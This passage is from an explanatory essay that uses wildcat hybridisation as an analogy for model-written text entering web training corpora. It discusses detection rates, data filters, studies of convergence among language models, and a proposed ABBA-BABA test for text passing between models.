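Model-written pages make up a larger share of new pages than of all pages because older pages remain online. If 30 of every 100 pages appeared after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and models wrote a third of those, they wrote 10 per cent of the total, which roughly matches the figures from Bestvater and colleagues. The Pew Research Center, which published the study, reports that only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a publication date. These pages may not be typical, so the estimate for newer pages is less certain.

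Visokay and colleagues estimate that models wrote or edited 33 per cent of the Common Crawl pages that are entirely in English, while Bestvater and colleagues had put the model-written share at 10 per cent a month earlier. Missed pages explain only part of the gap. Open Pangram catches about 73 per cent of fully model-written English text, so correcting for misses would raise the 10 per cent to about 14. The rest of the gap probably comes from what each team counted and how its detector was set. Visokay and colleagues included pages that a model had only edited, and their setting flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022. The setting that Bestvater and colleagues used flagged about 1 per cent of .com pages from 2021.

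An edited page is a hybrid of human and model text. Counting it as model text understates how much human writing survives, just as counting only purebred wildcats understates how much of the native gene pool survives. The difference may be modest, though, because models had produced a median of 77 per cent of the tokens in a set of 258 co-written texts that Visokay and colleagues used to compare detectors.

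Model text is also unevenly spread. Visokay and colleagues found it on 29.5 per cent of .com pages, about 6 per cent of .edu and .gov pages, and 17 per cent of pages with no English. It was on 11.6 per cent of pages from the best-connected sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent of pages from the least connected, such as small businesses and personal sites. A developer who favours well-linked sites therefore collects less of it.

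Since January 2025 the share of pages with model text has grown by about 8 percentage points a year, so the share without it fell from about 84 to 76 per cent in the latest year, a loss of roughly a tenth. On these figures, a developer who collected a fresh corpus from Common Crawl every year would face a migration rate, m, of about 0.1 per year. That is twice the rate that roughly fits the Scottish wildcats, whose generations last three years. The figure of 0.1 is an upper estimate, because it treats every edited page as wholly foreign.

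### What filters take out

Developers filter the raw archive before training, but the usual filters are designed to remove poor text rather than model-written text. *GneissWeb* (2025) lists the filtering steps behind FineWeb, a public training set of 15 trillion tokens. They exclude adult sites, pages that are probably not in English, and pages with too much repetition, too many short lines or too little punctuation. Models write fluent, well-punctuated paragraphs, so most of their text should pass. He and Govindan found that a fifth of sites were mostly model-written, even though they counted only pages that had passed the quality filter of Dolma, another public training set. That figure is a lower bound, because their detector often misses text from the newest models.

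FineWeb-Edu is a smaller version of FineWeb, selected for educational value by a filter built from ratings by one of Meta's Llama models. Any model trained on FineWeb-Edu therefore learns from text that a single language model helped select, even if humans wrote all of it.

A detector can remove much of the model text from a corpus, but not all of it. If 328 of 1,000 English pages contain model text, a detector that catches 73 per cent of those and wrongly flags 4.5 per cent of the human pages leaves about 90 model pages among 732, or 12 per cent. Open Pangram catches only 36 per cent of model text in other languages, so a starting share of 17 per cent falls to between 11 and 12 per cent, even if the detector flags no human text.

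The commercial detector Pangram 4 does better. In tests by Visokay and colleagues, it flagged two of 20,100 pages from before 2022 and caught 71 per cent of the model text in their non-English test set. A commercial detector would have cost He and Govindan over 300 times as much as the free one, by their estimate, and that difference matters when cleaning billions of pages.

Detection errors are also systematic. The model text that survives filtering is the text most like human writing, so filtering lowers the F_ST between the two stocks as well as the amount of model text. The human text that a detector removes tends to be formulaic. He and Govindan's program misclassified a site that hosts the Bible as model output, probably because the Bible appears so often in training data that its text is highly predictable to language models.

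*SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) scores whole batches of text rather than single pages. It measures how varied the vocabulary is, how quickly rare phrases run out, and how much three small language models disagree about how predictable the text is. It then calculates how much the batch differs from a sample written before generative AI. Legal, clinical and programming text needs separate thresholds because it is naturally repetitive. A simple threshold raised four times as many false alarms as intended. Developers can drop the worst-scoring batches, but they lose good text if they drop more than the contaminated share. The tests were small, and the contaminated data did not measurably harm the models trained on it, so Myakala and colleagues could not tell whether dropping batches helps.

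### Whether human writing is still a native stock

Gilestro's formula for how much variety human samples maintain assumes that the human source never changes. If people start to write like models, human samples no longer restore the variety that the models have lost, and the formula overstates how much remains.

Typical model habits have become more common on the web, but this does not show that people have changed their style, because the pages measured include ones that models wrote. Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes on recently published pages rose from 5.8 to 11.2 per 10,000 words between early 2023 and 2026, and Oxford commas from 34 to 56. If people's own use of the dash had not changed and models wrote 35 per cent of the recent pages, model pages would need about 21 dashes per 10,000 words to produce the new average, which is a plausible rate at some three and a half times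 the human one.

The measured increase also depends on the starting point. Words such as "delve", "crucial" and "tapestry" became more than twice as common between early 2023 and 2026, but about two thirds of that rise came in the first six months, when models had written few pages. From mid-2023 to 2026, their frequency rose by only about a fifth.

Dolezal and colleagues looked for a loss of variety across the whole web. Pages that a model wrote or helped to write were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages were (0.070 against 0.053, where 1 means identical). In months with more model text, the sampled pages were also more alike in meaning, with a correlation of 0.47. The correlation for writing style was 0.24, which could easily be chance (p = 0.17). Even so, 83 per cent of the Americans they surveyed believed that individual styles were disappearing. The monthly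 samples included both human and model pages, so the rise in similarity could come entirely from the model pages.

*The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) reviews evidence that stylistic variety is falling on Reddit and in scientific writing, and that college essays written by models vary less than those by people. *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) cites an experiment in which writers with help from GPT-4 produced better stories that were also more alike. These results concern text that people wrote with a model's help, or collections that may contain such text, which in genetic terms are hybrids. To find out whether unassisted human writing, the native stock, has also changed, researchers would need text that people certainly wrote without help, such as handwritten exams from before and after 2022. Sourati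 and colleagues expect a change because people tend to match the tone of what they read, and because voice assistants have already led some users to soften their accents.

Even a slow change in human usage would matter over many generations. In the earlier example of a word that every model underuses by 10 per cent, human text made up a tenth of each new corpus and kept the word at about half its original frequency. If people also moved 5 per cent of the way towards the corpus's usage in each round, the word's frequency would keep falling instead of settling. It would drop by about 2 per cent per round and halve about every 33 rounds.

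It is already difficult to collect new text that is certain to be human-written. To compare people with models, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, paid crowd workers to answer three prompts, but discarded the answers because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

### How alike models are

Schaeffer and colleagues wanted that human comparison in order to test a widely noticed claim. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, reported that language models give similar answers to open-ended requests, whether one model answers repeatedly or different models answer. In its best-known example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and the answers seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Jiang and colleagues converted each answer into a list of numbers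 that represents its meaning and compared the lists on a scale where 1 means identical. In 79 per cent of cases, a single model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that answers to unrelated requests are too weak a baseline, because two metaphors about time resemble each other more than either resembles a blurb for an invented religion, whoever wrote them. They instead compared answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but less than the first comparison suggested.

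They also checked the two clusters by counting what each answer compared time to. Among 2,150 of the original answers, which came from 43 models, 90 per cent compared time to a river and only 3 per cent to weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tested.

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the models differ from one another. They pooled 1,250 answers to each request, picked the 50 most similar, and counted the models that had written them. The average was about eight. It would be one if every model kept to its own range of answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that it would be about 22 if the answers did not depend on the model. By this measure, at least, F_ST among models is well above 0.

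Parikh avoided having to measure similarity by asking for single words. He sent each of 96 requests, such as "Name a tree", to 105 models eight times and counted exact matches. In 28 categories, one answer made up at least 80 per cent of the total. Oak accounted for 95 per cent of trees, so H for that request across all the models is at most 0.10. When Parikh asked the models to pick a word, 46 per cent of the answers were "serendipity".

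The human baseline for this test comes from a study of American undergraduates published in 2004, before language models could have influenced them. Models' answers were more concentrated than the students' in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer in a category made up 69 per cent of models' answers and 36 per cent of students'. Only 31 per cent of students named oak first when listing trees. In one of the two exceptions, 66 per cent of students named their own country, while models spread their answers across Japan, France and Canada. The comparison is imperfect because the students listed as many examples as they could, and Parikh used only their first answers. A broader group of people would probably have given even more varied answers.

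Drift cannot easily explain the missing answers. Fourteen per cent of students named orange as their first fruit, but models gave it 3 times in 828. Sampling error should barely affect such a common answer, whereas sharpening would suppress it. Copying word frequencies does not explain the pattern either. If models chose among their answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text, the leading answer would make up about 12 per cent of responses on average, but it made up 63 per cent. This comparison is crude, because a word's overall frequency differs from how often people offer it as an example of a tree or a fruit.

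### Three ways to become alike

Models could have become similar in three ways, each with a parallel in biology:

| Explanation | Parallel in biology | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Text flows between models | Introgression | Models with later training data share more of other models' peculiar answers |
| Models share an ancestry, because they learned from much the same human text | Common descent | Models are alike before any later tuning, even if their data contains no model text |
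| Developers select for the same qualities after pretraining | Similar selection in separate populations | Models differ after pretraining and become alike as developers tune them |

*Artificial Hivemind* measured finished models. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Alexandrine Fortier, Hazel Chen and Peter West tried to find the stage of training at which similarity appears. They used four open models, two from the Tülu 3 family and two from OLMo 3, whose developers had released copies from each stage. After pretraining, the developers trained the models on example instructions and answers, then on people's preferences between answers, and finally with rewards for correct results.

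Fortier, Chen and West gave each copy 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each. After instruction tuning, the answers to most requests already had an average similarity above 0.7, and the later stages raised it only slightly. The requests ranked in a similar order of uniformity at every stage, with rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.99 between stages. Preference training therefore did not cause most of the convergence. But a similarity of 0.7 is weak evidence that the ideas were alike, because Schaeffer and colleagues found about the same similarity between different ideas.

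Their experiments with metaphors avoid that objection because they count ideas. They tuned a Llama 3.1 base model on 950 ordinary questions and answers, plus 30 metaphors to teach it the format. None of the 30 metaphors was about the five test topics (time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope) or used the comparisons that models usually make for them. The tuned model still favoured a particular comparison for every topic except hope, so those preferences did not come from the examples.

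Fortier, Chen and West then added one metaphor for each topic to the training examples and tuned the model again. When the metaphor was already the model's most common one, its share of the answers rose to between 48 and 92 per cent, depending on the topic, but when it was the sixth most common, it reached only 1 to 12 per cent. The model did not adopt a far-fetched metaphor comparing time to a sandwich, and still called time a river in 48 per cent of its answers. They conclude that instruction tuning can amplify a preference but hardly introduce one.

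That conclusion depends on how often a phrase is repeated. When Fortier, Chen and West repeated an implausible metaphor for time in the tuning data, the model learned it after five to seven copies. Seven copies among nearly 1,000 examples is 0.7 per cent of the data, and a developer who distils a popular model could easily include that model's most common phrases at a higher rate. The study used one small model and a tuning set far smaller than commercial ones, so the amount of repetition needed may differ elsewhere.

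They also found the preferences in models that no one had tuned. Three pretrained models completed the words "time is" with varied metaphors, from a rubber band to a worm. When the prompt began with a chatbot's cheerful opening, "Sure! Happy to help", Llama compared time to a river in 87 per cent of completions, while OLMo 3 and Qwen3 compared it to a thief in 85 and 76 per cent. All three most often compared doubt to a shadow and language to a bridge. Replacing the chatbot's opening with three well-known metaphors about other topics had a similar effect on the answers about time.

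Parikh's results from one-word requests are consistent with this. Before tuning, 23 per cent of answers from an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters matched the most common answer among all 105 models. The share rose to 54 per cent after instruction tuning and 57 per cent at the end of training. Before tuning, the model already ranked that common answer first among the main candidates in 68 per cent of categories. Instruction tuning did not change this figure, but it raised the probability of answers that already ranked first. The genetic parallel is selection on variation that a population already has.

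The two studies make preference training an unlikely main cause, but they do not show whether the cause is shared ancestry or text passing between models. Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Qwen3 came out after chatbot text had begun to fill the web, so the pretrained models may have learned to prefer rivers and thieves partly from other models' output. Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge, and Fortier, Chen and West suggest this may be because it had seen more chatbot-style text in pretraining.

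Some of Parikh's results suggest that models share answers because of common ancestry. Models from the same family shared unusual answers more often than their general habits would predict, and 56 of 93 models had a relative as their nearest neighbour, against 43 expected. But relatives may also share answers because they learn from one another's text. Selection can also make relatives differ, as with two DeepSeek models that were tuned differently from the same pretrained base and gave different leading answers in 40 of the 96 categories.

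The evidence for flow is weaker. Model-generated text on the web grew steadily from 2023 to 2026, so if it were the main cause of conformity, newer models should conform more. They do in the GPT, Gemini, Grok and Qwen families, but several recent Claude models conform less than earlier ones. Across the six largest families, conformity rose slightly with release order, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.42) when Parikh compared models of the same size class.

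"Serendipity" is a better candidate for a foreign allele. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo model never picked the word in 199 attempts before tuning, but picked it 14 per cent of the time after instruction tuning. In some of its tuning examples, a model-written program supplies random words, most often "serendipity". The word appeared only 21 times in those examples, and in 395 of the 2.15 million tuning examples overall. Parikh treats the link between the tuning data and the model's choices as a correlation, and two smaller model families never produced the word at any stage.

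### How geneticists tell ancestry from gene flow

Biologists face the same problem when two populations share an unusual allele. Both may have inherited it from a common ancestor, or one may have received it from the other through hybridisation. The ABBA-BABA test distinguishes between these cases by adding two more populations to the comparison.

To test whether domestic cats have passed genes to Scottish wildcats, we need a close relative of the Scottish wildcats that has had little contact with domestic cats. Spanish wildcats could serve. We also need a more distant species, such as the leopard cat, to show which form of a gene is older. We can call the older form A and the newer form B, and list the form each cat carries in a fixed order: Spanish wildcat, Scottish wildcat, domestic cat, leopard cat.

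At most places in the genome where the forms differ, they follow the family tree and tell us nothing. The useful places are the two kinds that contradict it:

- **ABBA**: the Scottish wildcat and the domestic cat share the newer form, and the Spanish wildcat lacks it.
- **BABA**: the Spanish wildcat and the domestic cat share the newer form, and the Scottish wildcat lacks it.

Both patterns can arise without hybridisation. The common ancestors of all these cats carried some places with both A and B, and their descendants kept one or the other by chance. Chance has no reason to favour Scotland over Spain, so shared ancestry should produce equal numbers of the two patterns. Gene flow from domestic cats into Scotland adds to ABBA only. The statistic D measures the imbalance:

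D = (ABBA − BABA) / (ABBA + BABA)

With 300 ABBA places and 200 BABA places, D is 100/500 = 0.2. If the two patterns were equally likely, 500 independent places would split into about 250 each, give or take 11, so 300 is very unlikely to arise by chance. But animals inherit neighbouring places in a genome together, so the places are not independent. Geneticists estimate the uncertainty by leaving out one stretch of the genome at a time and recalculating D.

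The D statistic compares two populations, so it misses gene flow that reaches both equally. If domestic cats had contributed as many genes to Spanish wildcats as to Scottish ones, D would be close to 0 despite plenty of hybridisation.

### The same test for models

In the equivalent comparison for models, a developer would train two models, in place of the two wildcat populations, with the same recipe on nearly the same text. Only one corpus would contain output from a suspected donor, such as a popular chatbot. Human answers from before 2022 would replace the leopard cat as the reference for identifying the older answers. Each question would correspond to one position in the genome, and the useful questions would be those to which the donor gives an answer that people rarely give.

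Suppose the donor gives an unusual answer to 2,000 questions. The exposed model alone shares 70 of those answers, and the unexposed model alone shares 40. D is then 30/110, or about 0.27. If exposure made no difference, the 110 answers would split into about 55 each, give or take 5, so the excess would be good evidence of flow. With Parikh's 96 questions, the same rates would give about three answers against two, a difference too small to be evidence of flow. This may explain why Parikh's strictest test found no significant link in any of 5,460 pairs of models, though that test had a different design.

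A developer could use archives of old text to build one corpus that stops at the end of 2021 and another that stops in 2026. This is easy to do, but people's own usage also changed between those dates. If more people now write "tapestry" after seeing it in chatbots' answers, a model trained on the later corpus would share the donor's word without having read any of the donor's text.

Using two copies of a single 2026 corpus, and removing the donor's text from one, avoids this difference in dates. The developer should remove an equal amount of other text from the second copy, matched for subject and website, to keep them the same size. The detector will miss some of the donor's text, so the cleaned copy will still contain a little of it and D will come out too low. Human pages removed by mistake should matter less, unless they contain the donor's characteristic words.

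Training is random, so two models trained on the same corpus would differ somewhat. The developer would need several models trained on each corpus to see whether the difference between corpora exceeds the difference between runs. It would also be best to compare the models before any tuning, because tuning data that another chatbot helped to write would carry model text into both. D would not detect that text, just as it does not detect domestic genes that reach both wildcat populations.

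The same models could test the other explanations. If the exposed and cleared models answer alike and D is near 0, the donor's text does not explain the similarity, so their shared human text or recipe must. If they become much more alike only after the developer tunes both with the same examples, selection is contributing. Tuning copies of one model on different sets of examples, some human-written and some distilled, would show how much the choice of examples matters.

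Barbaro and colleagues pretrained models on FineWeb as it stands, on FineWeb without the text that a detector flagged as generated, and on FineWeb with some of the human text removed. The model trained only on apparently human text performed better than the one trained on unfiltered FineWeb, despite having less text to learn from. They compared how capable the models were. Someone could also put several thousand one-word questions to the same models, and to the chatbots most likely to have written the flagged text, and count how many unusual answers each model shares with each chatbot.
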